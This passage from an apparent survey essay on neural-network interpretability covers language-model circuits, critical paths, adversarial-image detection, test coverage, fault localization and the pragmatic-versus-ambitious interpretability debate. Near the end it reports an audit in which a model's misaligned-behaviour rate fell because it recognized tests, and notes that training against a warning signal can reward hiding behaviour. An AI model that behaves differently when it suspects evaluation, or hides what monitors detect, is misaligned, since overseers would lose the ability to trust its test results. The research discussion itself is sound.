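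They measure the model's preference with the logarithm of how many times more likely the right verb is than the wrong one. On average, this was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 when they replaced the subject with its opposite. They then tested the circuit in two ways:

- For necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with averages. The preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%.
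- For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with those from the opposite sentence. The preference went from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to −3.48.

Yao and colleagues call a circuit "sufficient" if changing only the circuit changes the model's answer to the one that corresponds to the circuit's new activations. For critical paths, "sufficient" means that the path can produce the answer with the rest of the model removed. In Yao and colleagues' test, the rest of the model keeps running normally, so there is less need to compensate for missing parts.

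They also measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through a particular head. For a neuron $n$ at the subject and a head $h$, they calculate

$$\text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ \text{block } h).$$

To measure the first term, they give the neuron its activation from the opposite sentence. For the second, they make the same change but hold what the head carries from the neuron's position at its original value. If changing one neuron moves the model 10% of the way from "is" to "are", but only 2% with the head held fixed in this way, then the other 8 points, or four-fifths of the neuron's effect, passed through the head. For a neuron that comes after the head, they change the head and then restore the neuron to its original activation.

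A critical path has no equivalent of this measurement. The list for the sheepdog includes a channel in layer 4 and another in layer 12, but doesn't show whether the first affects the label through the second. The measurement can still miss a route that has a substitute. If either of two heads can carry the whole signal, blocking only one makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. Yao and colleagues partly guard against this by also blocking both heads together when deciding whether a neuron belongs to either route.

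Applying this method to copies of the model saved during training showed that the circuit changed while the behaviour stayed much the same. After 2,000 training steps, the model was already 99% accurate. It took about 555 neurons at the subject to account for at least half of the preference, and most of the signal passed through heads in layer 15. By the end of training, accuracy was 95%, but 31 neurons were enough, and the main route went through a head in layer 13.

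The final circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues didn't use to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, they measured a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, and the figures for sentences with relative clauses were similar or better. But the circuit failed when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", and its description gives a reader no reason to expect this failure.

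A reader also wouldn't expect the errors the model makes at the end of training, which occur when a noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as in "The key to the cabinets". The ten neurons respond to the subject, and the description doesn't explain how another noun could interfere. For most sentences, a reader can use the description to predict correctly that the verb will match the subject, but knowing English grammar is enough for that. Unlike a bare list, the description also lets a reader predict what an intervention will do. If you give the subject neurons their plural activations, the model should move towards "are".

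The circuit is incomplete in other ways. Yao and colleagues included some neurons by hand and say that this involved several judgement calls. They also leave out the first layer's neurons. Removing those neurons disrupts the model in general, and they may be the ones that recognize whether the subject is singular or plural. The circuit explains less about how the model gets that information than about how it carries and uses it.

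### Do circuits help people predict a model?

In these studies, the researchers who found the circuits also made the predictions. They knew the model well and had often chosen the task because it looked tractable. Their success doesn't show that a reader would predict as well from the published description alone.

Ameisen and colleagues use language models to rate how interpretable individual features are, but leave readers to judge whether the groups of features make sense. Lindsey and colleagues say the raw graphs aren't much use without the interactive display they built. They report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. These times show how quickly experts reach an interpretation, which could still be wrong.

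A direct test would be easy to design. You could give one group of people the labelled circuit for sentences about Mary and John, a second group the same 26 heads without labels, and a third group only some examples of the model's answers. All three would predict the model's answers to new sentences, including some with both names repeated. If the first group did no better than the third, the labelled circuit would have added nothing useful to what people could learn from the examples.

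### Is a large model too complex for a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that research on circuits is unlikely to succeed with advanced models. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, one could presumably have built a far smaller model.

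They add that a short explanation leaves out exceptions, and that exceptions are often where an AI system becomes dangerous. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months identifying a group of nodes involved in one task, but these nodes performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about size applies to an explanation of the whole model. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter, because most of what the model has learned is irrelevant to that behaviour. The circuit in Pythia-1b contains about one in 6,000 of the neurons in the part of the model that Yao and colleagues searched, and someone who understood it could write a tiny program that matches verbs to subjects. If a model had ten million such behaviours and each took a kilobyte to describe, the descriptions would fill ten gigabytes.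 Nobody could read them all, but each would still explain one behaviour. A critical path is supposed to explain only one decision, so the size of the whole model is no objection to it.

But even narrow behaviours can be too complicated to describe in a paragraph. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind simple responses their most consistent finding. They say a faithful description apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph, and they present their diagrams as simplifications of it. They argue that researchers can use the graphs to form hypotheses they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, then test them with simpler experiments. They expect this to become more valuable as models improve and their mechanisms become harder to guess.

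The objection about exceptions is the hardest to answer. The name circuit doesn't fully explain how the model handles sentences with two repeated names, and the verb circuit fails after an adverb, though both kinds of sentence differ only slightly from those the researchers had studied. The descriptions are least reliable for unusual inputs, where an explanation would be most useful. They work well for typical inputs, but people could usually have predicted the model's answers to those anyway.

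Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers have used it to make models more honest. Lindsey and colleagues see such methods as complementary to their own. A pattern associated with honesty may be enough to detect or change a behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model got from "Dallas" to "Austin".

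Lindsey and colleagues accept much of the criticism when it comes to safety audits. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

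## What is an unlabelled path good for?

A defender of unlabelled paths could argue that a program can use them even if people can't interpret them. Nobody has to know what channel 301 responds to for a program to use paths to detect altered photographs. As long as the gates start from the same value every time, the program can compare one photograph's path with another's, even if a different path would have reproduced the label equally well. It's also much easier to measure whether such a program works than whether a person has understood something.

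### Catching altered photographs

Wang and colleagues made adversarial images with a standard attack. It calculates how each pixel should change to make a chosen wrong class more likely, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction, and repeats this ten times. They compared the gates for the altered image, layer by layer, with those for the original photograph and for 50 photographs of the wrong class.

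When researchers altered an image of a tabby cat so that the network classified it as a "car wheel", its path diverged from the original image's path in the middle layers and joined the typical paths of car wheels in higher layers. The pattern was much the same when an untargeted attack made the network answer "borzoi". But when the target was "tiger cat", the researchers could hardly tell the paths apart, because the paths for the two kinds of cat overlap even without an attack.

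The agreement in the high layers arises partly because training fits the gates to the network's answer, which is now "car wheel". The useful sign is probably the mismatch between early gates that suit a cat and late gates that suit a wheel.

Wang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers to tell the paths of altered images from those of real ones. They tested the classifiers on one real image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an altered copy of each image. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which give the chance that a classifier rates a random altered image as more likely to be altered than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5.

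| Classifier | Trained on 1 real image per class | Trained on 5 | Trained on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.904 |

One image per class was nearly enough, which supports the paper's claim that paths are an efficient representation. An earlier method, which looks for inconsistent features, scored 0.847. That figure comes from the earlier method's paper, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same images or attacks.

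They tested the detector only on targeted attacks with randomly assigned targets, which are usually far from the true class. They left out untargeted attacks because most end in a class similar to the true one, where the paths are hard to distinguish. But an attacker may be content with any mistake, and confusing two similar classes, such as two speed-limit signs, can be serious.

Wang and colleagues conclude that paths can be used to defend against attacks. How useful this defence is depends on how rare attacks are. With an AUC of about 0.92, a detector might catch 84% of altered images while wrongly flagging 16% of unaltered ones. If one image in 1,000 is altered, the detector would wrongly flag about 190 images for every altered image it caught.

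### Measuring how well tests cover a network

Software engineers judge a set of tests partly by how much of the program it runs. A program that returns the larger of two numbers has one path for when the first is larger and another for when the second is. A tester who has tried only the first case can see that the other path is untested. *NPC* (neuron path coverage; Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to neural networks.

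They select paths using layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gates. This technique starts from the score for the predicted class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer according to how much each contributed. They then add neurons to the path, largest share first, until the shares add up to a set fraction of the score.

For a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the path contained 41% of the neurons in each layer on average. Switching these off changed the network's label for 99.3% of the training images, while switching off all the others changed it for 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, the path contained only 17.9% of the neurons. Switching off the path changed the label for 100% of images, and switching off the rest changed it for 0.1%. The paths were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient, without any amplification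 of the remaining neurons.

To measure coverage, Xie and colleagues sort the paths of each class's training images into groups and merge each group into one typical path. They compare a test image's path with every typical path for its predicted class. In each layer, they divide the number of neurons the two paths share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the paths share 8 neurons and 14 appear in at least one path, the overlap is 8/14, or about 0.571. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal buckets, so this image fills the bucket from 0.570 to 0.575. Coverage is the share of all buckets that the test images fill. A second version compares how strongly the neurons on a typical path are active.

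A good measure should rise when a test set includes more inputs on which the network fails. Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 ordinary images with misclassified or adversarial ones. Both versions of path coverage generally rose, and more steadily than older measures. One of those, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that the tests activate, and a few images can bring it to 100%.

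They also found that coverage correlated strongly with how evenly the network's predictions were distributed over the classes, at least in test sets of 500 images. This follows partly from how coverage is defined. With ten classes, four groups per class, five layers per group and 200 buckets per layer, there are 40,000 buckets, but an image can fill only the buckets of its predicted class. If the network labels every test image "dog", coverage can't exceed 10%.

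The missing labels matter when a tester wants to improve coverage. In the program that compares two numbers, the tester can cover an untested path by entering a larger second number. But if no test image has an overlap of 0.570 to 0.575 with the third typical path for dogs in layer 7, the tester doesn't know what sort of dog to photograph. Xie and colleagues call their measures interpretable because an interpretation technique selects the neurons, but that doesn't help the tester choose a photograph. Looking at the images in a group helps a little. In a network for handwritten digits, for instance, one group of fours looked like nines.

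### Looking for a faulty path

Paths might also show where a network goes wrong. For ordinary software, engineers compare the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. A scoring rule called Tarantula divides the share of failing tests that run a line by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. A line that runs in 80% of the failing tests and 20% of the passing ones scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8.

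*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, with rules like this, to find suspicious neurons and join them into paths. The method then generates images that activate the neurons on a suspicious path in stages, keeping earlier neurons active while activating the next. The paper reports a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that ranks neurons one by one.

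Hashemifar and colleagues attribute this to studying whole paths. But when they generated the images by ordinary gradient ascent, without the stages, their path method reached only 60.61%, well below DeepFault. So the path alone doesn't account for the advantage, much of which seems to come from how they generated the images.

It's also unclear what counts as a fault. Hashemifar and colleagues note that a wrong output from an ordinary program reveals a bug, but nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. A path that is often active during mistakes may simply be one that hard-to-classify photographs activate. A firmer test of fault localization would be to damage a few weights and check whether the method finds them.

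### A routing map for doctors

In June 2026, the University of Guelph presented routing path visualization as a "sanity check" for users such as doctors reading MRI scans. Safdari (2026) explains in *Showing AI's Work*, an article for the university, that the technique is designed for capsule networks, so it can't be applied directly to a classifier like VGG-16.

A capsule is a small group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers, treated as an arrow, instead of a single number. According to *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), the arrow's length represents how strongly the capsule is active, and its direction represents properties such as the thickness of a pen stroke. For each image, the network repeatedly adjusts how much each capsule contributes to those in the next layer, giving more weight to capsules whose outputs fit the capsule above. This routing is part of the network's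 own computation, unlike control gates, which a researcher adds afterwards. Routing path visualization traces the routing back to the image and shows how much of each region reached the capsule for a class such as "dog".

The researchers tried the method on telescope images, where the network was used to detect light from exploded stars reflected off dust, and on brain scans. In the brain scans, they found that the network sometimes classified tumours partly by the outline of the skull or the position of the slice. Some types of tumour may have been more common at certain slice positions in the data, in which case the network had learned a shortcut.

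This is a valuable discovery about a medical classifier, but it doesn't support the case for unreadable paths. The result is a heat map, and the researchers could spot the problem because they recognized a skull, whereas a list of capsule numbers wouldn't have helped them.

It is also not evidence that the technique works as a check for doctors. Neither Safdari's article nor the abstract of *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization* (Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test with doctors or other users. To use it as a check, a doctor would have to notice a misplaced highlight during ordinary work and then decide whether to distrust the diagnosis. Bhullar and colleagues make the more modest claim that the maps help people "speculate" about how the network makes a prediction.

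*Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (2023) tested several capsule networks on four image collections and found that their representations may be less cleanly separated, and less closely tied to parts and wholes, than researchers often claim. So we can't safely assume that one capsule responds to a dog's nose and another to its ears, and that the routing assembles them into a dog.

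### Does a useful path explain anything?

Wang and colleagues' detector shows that paths carry information about whether someone has altered an image. But a path can't contain anything about the image that the first layer's activations don't, because you can calculate everything that happens later in the network, including the gates, from those activations and the weights.

The path may still make the information easier to use, because a classifier can learn more easily from 4,000 well-chosen numbers than from millions. You could test this by training the same detectors on each channel's average activation, which would also give about 4,000 numbers. You could also train them on the network's output probabilities alone. The attack may make the network assign its answer an unusually high probability, and the gates could reflect this because they are fitted to those probabilities. Wang and colleagues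 report neither comparison. If activations worked as well, they would be the better choice, because they take only one run of the network, while the path takes 30 training steps for every image.

Even if a detector based on paths outperformed the alternatives, it would show only that something had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues claim that the network's failure is "mainly caused by" the divergence of the paths. But a network that gives a different answer must have computed something different somewhere, so we should expect some divergence whatever the cause. To test their claim, you could put the original activations back into the channels where the paths separate and see whether the answer returns to "tabby cat". If it did, you would know where the alteration took effect, but not whether it had hidden the cat's stripes or imitated the spokes of a wheel.

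How to repair a failure often depends on its cause. Hashemifar and colleagues list possible causes of trouble in a network, including a learning rate that is too high, badly chosen initial weights and unsuitable training data. Each needs a different remedy, and an engineer can't tell from a suspicious path which to try. In the brain scan case, by contrast, the researchers could see what to change in the data once they suspected that the network relied on the position of the slice. On the epistemic view, which ties explanation to understanding, that reliance counts as an explanation of the failure, while a suspicious path is only a sign that something may be wrong.

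### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers who study language models disagree about how much understanding they should aim for. The two positions imply different judgments of a critical path that is useful but unreadable, although the dispute isn't about critical paths.

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain why they have stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a "proxy task" that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

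Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its failure rate in tests for misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change of direction, Nanda stresses that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods.

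Nanda's team also report that classifiers built on the more interpretable features of sparse autoencoders mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. Interpretable parts therefore don't necessarily make a better detector, which supports the case for unlabelled paths. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective. The detector of altered images is much like a probe, except that it uses gates instead of activations.

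A pragmatist could therefore accept an unreadable path if it beat an ordinary probe on a problem that matters. The 2018 experiment does not show whether it would. Nanda and his colleagues also warn against tools that succeed on a proxy task for the wrong reasons, such as a lie detector that catches only models that openly state their intention to lie. A path detector that catches only attacks with distant targets has a similar weakness.

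They still want to understand models. One of the proxy tasks they suggest is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and a bare path would be little use for that. But they care more about results than names. They say their approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that it's unimportant whether it is. They could answer the survey's objection in the same way, and use a path without claiming that it explains anything.

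Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and can mislead, while a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that we need to know why a fix works to know when it will stop working, which matters if future AI systems are very different from current ones.

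Gao proposes two measures of progress. The first is whether researchers can describe what activates each feature accurately enough to replace its real activations with ones simulated from the description, without making the model worse. An unlabelled path has no descriptions to test. The second is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers could test an unlabelled path for this, but the published ones would probably do badly, because the gates amplify some channels and Khakzar and colleagues found dead neurons among the selected neurons. Critical paths wouldn't be unusual in doing badly, since Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

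He sees progress in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. In these models, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can account for a behaviour roughly as complex as choosing between Mary and John, which took 26 whole attention heads in GPT-2 small. But he concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

Someone replying to his post argued that the goal is unattainable because a person can't hold all the detail that an AI system has absorbed from the world. They added that even a merely robust explanation is hard to reach when models contain components that take over from missing ones or work against the right answer. The circuit for Mary and John contains both kinds of component.

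Another reply defends Gao by arguing that pragmatic tools have a limit, because training a model against a warning signal rewards hiding what the signal detects. The path detector could fail in a similar way. The attack in the 2018 experiment was not designed to evade the detector, but an attacker who knew about it could look for changes that produce both the wrong label and an ordinary-looking path. Understanding what the first attack did to the network might let someone anticipate this second attack before the detector failed, which the detector's score alone would not.
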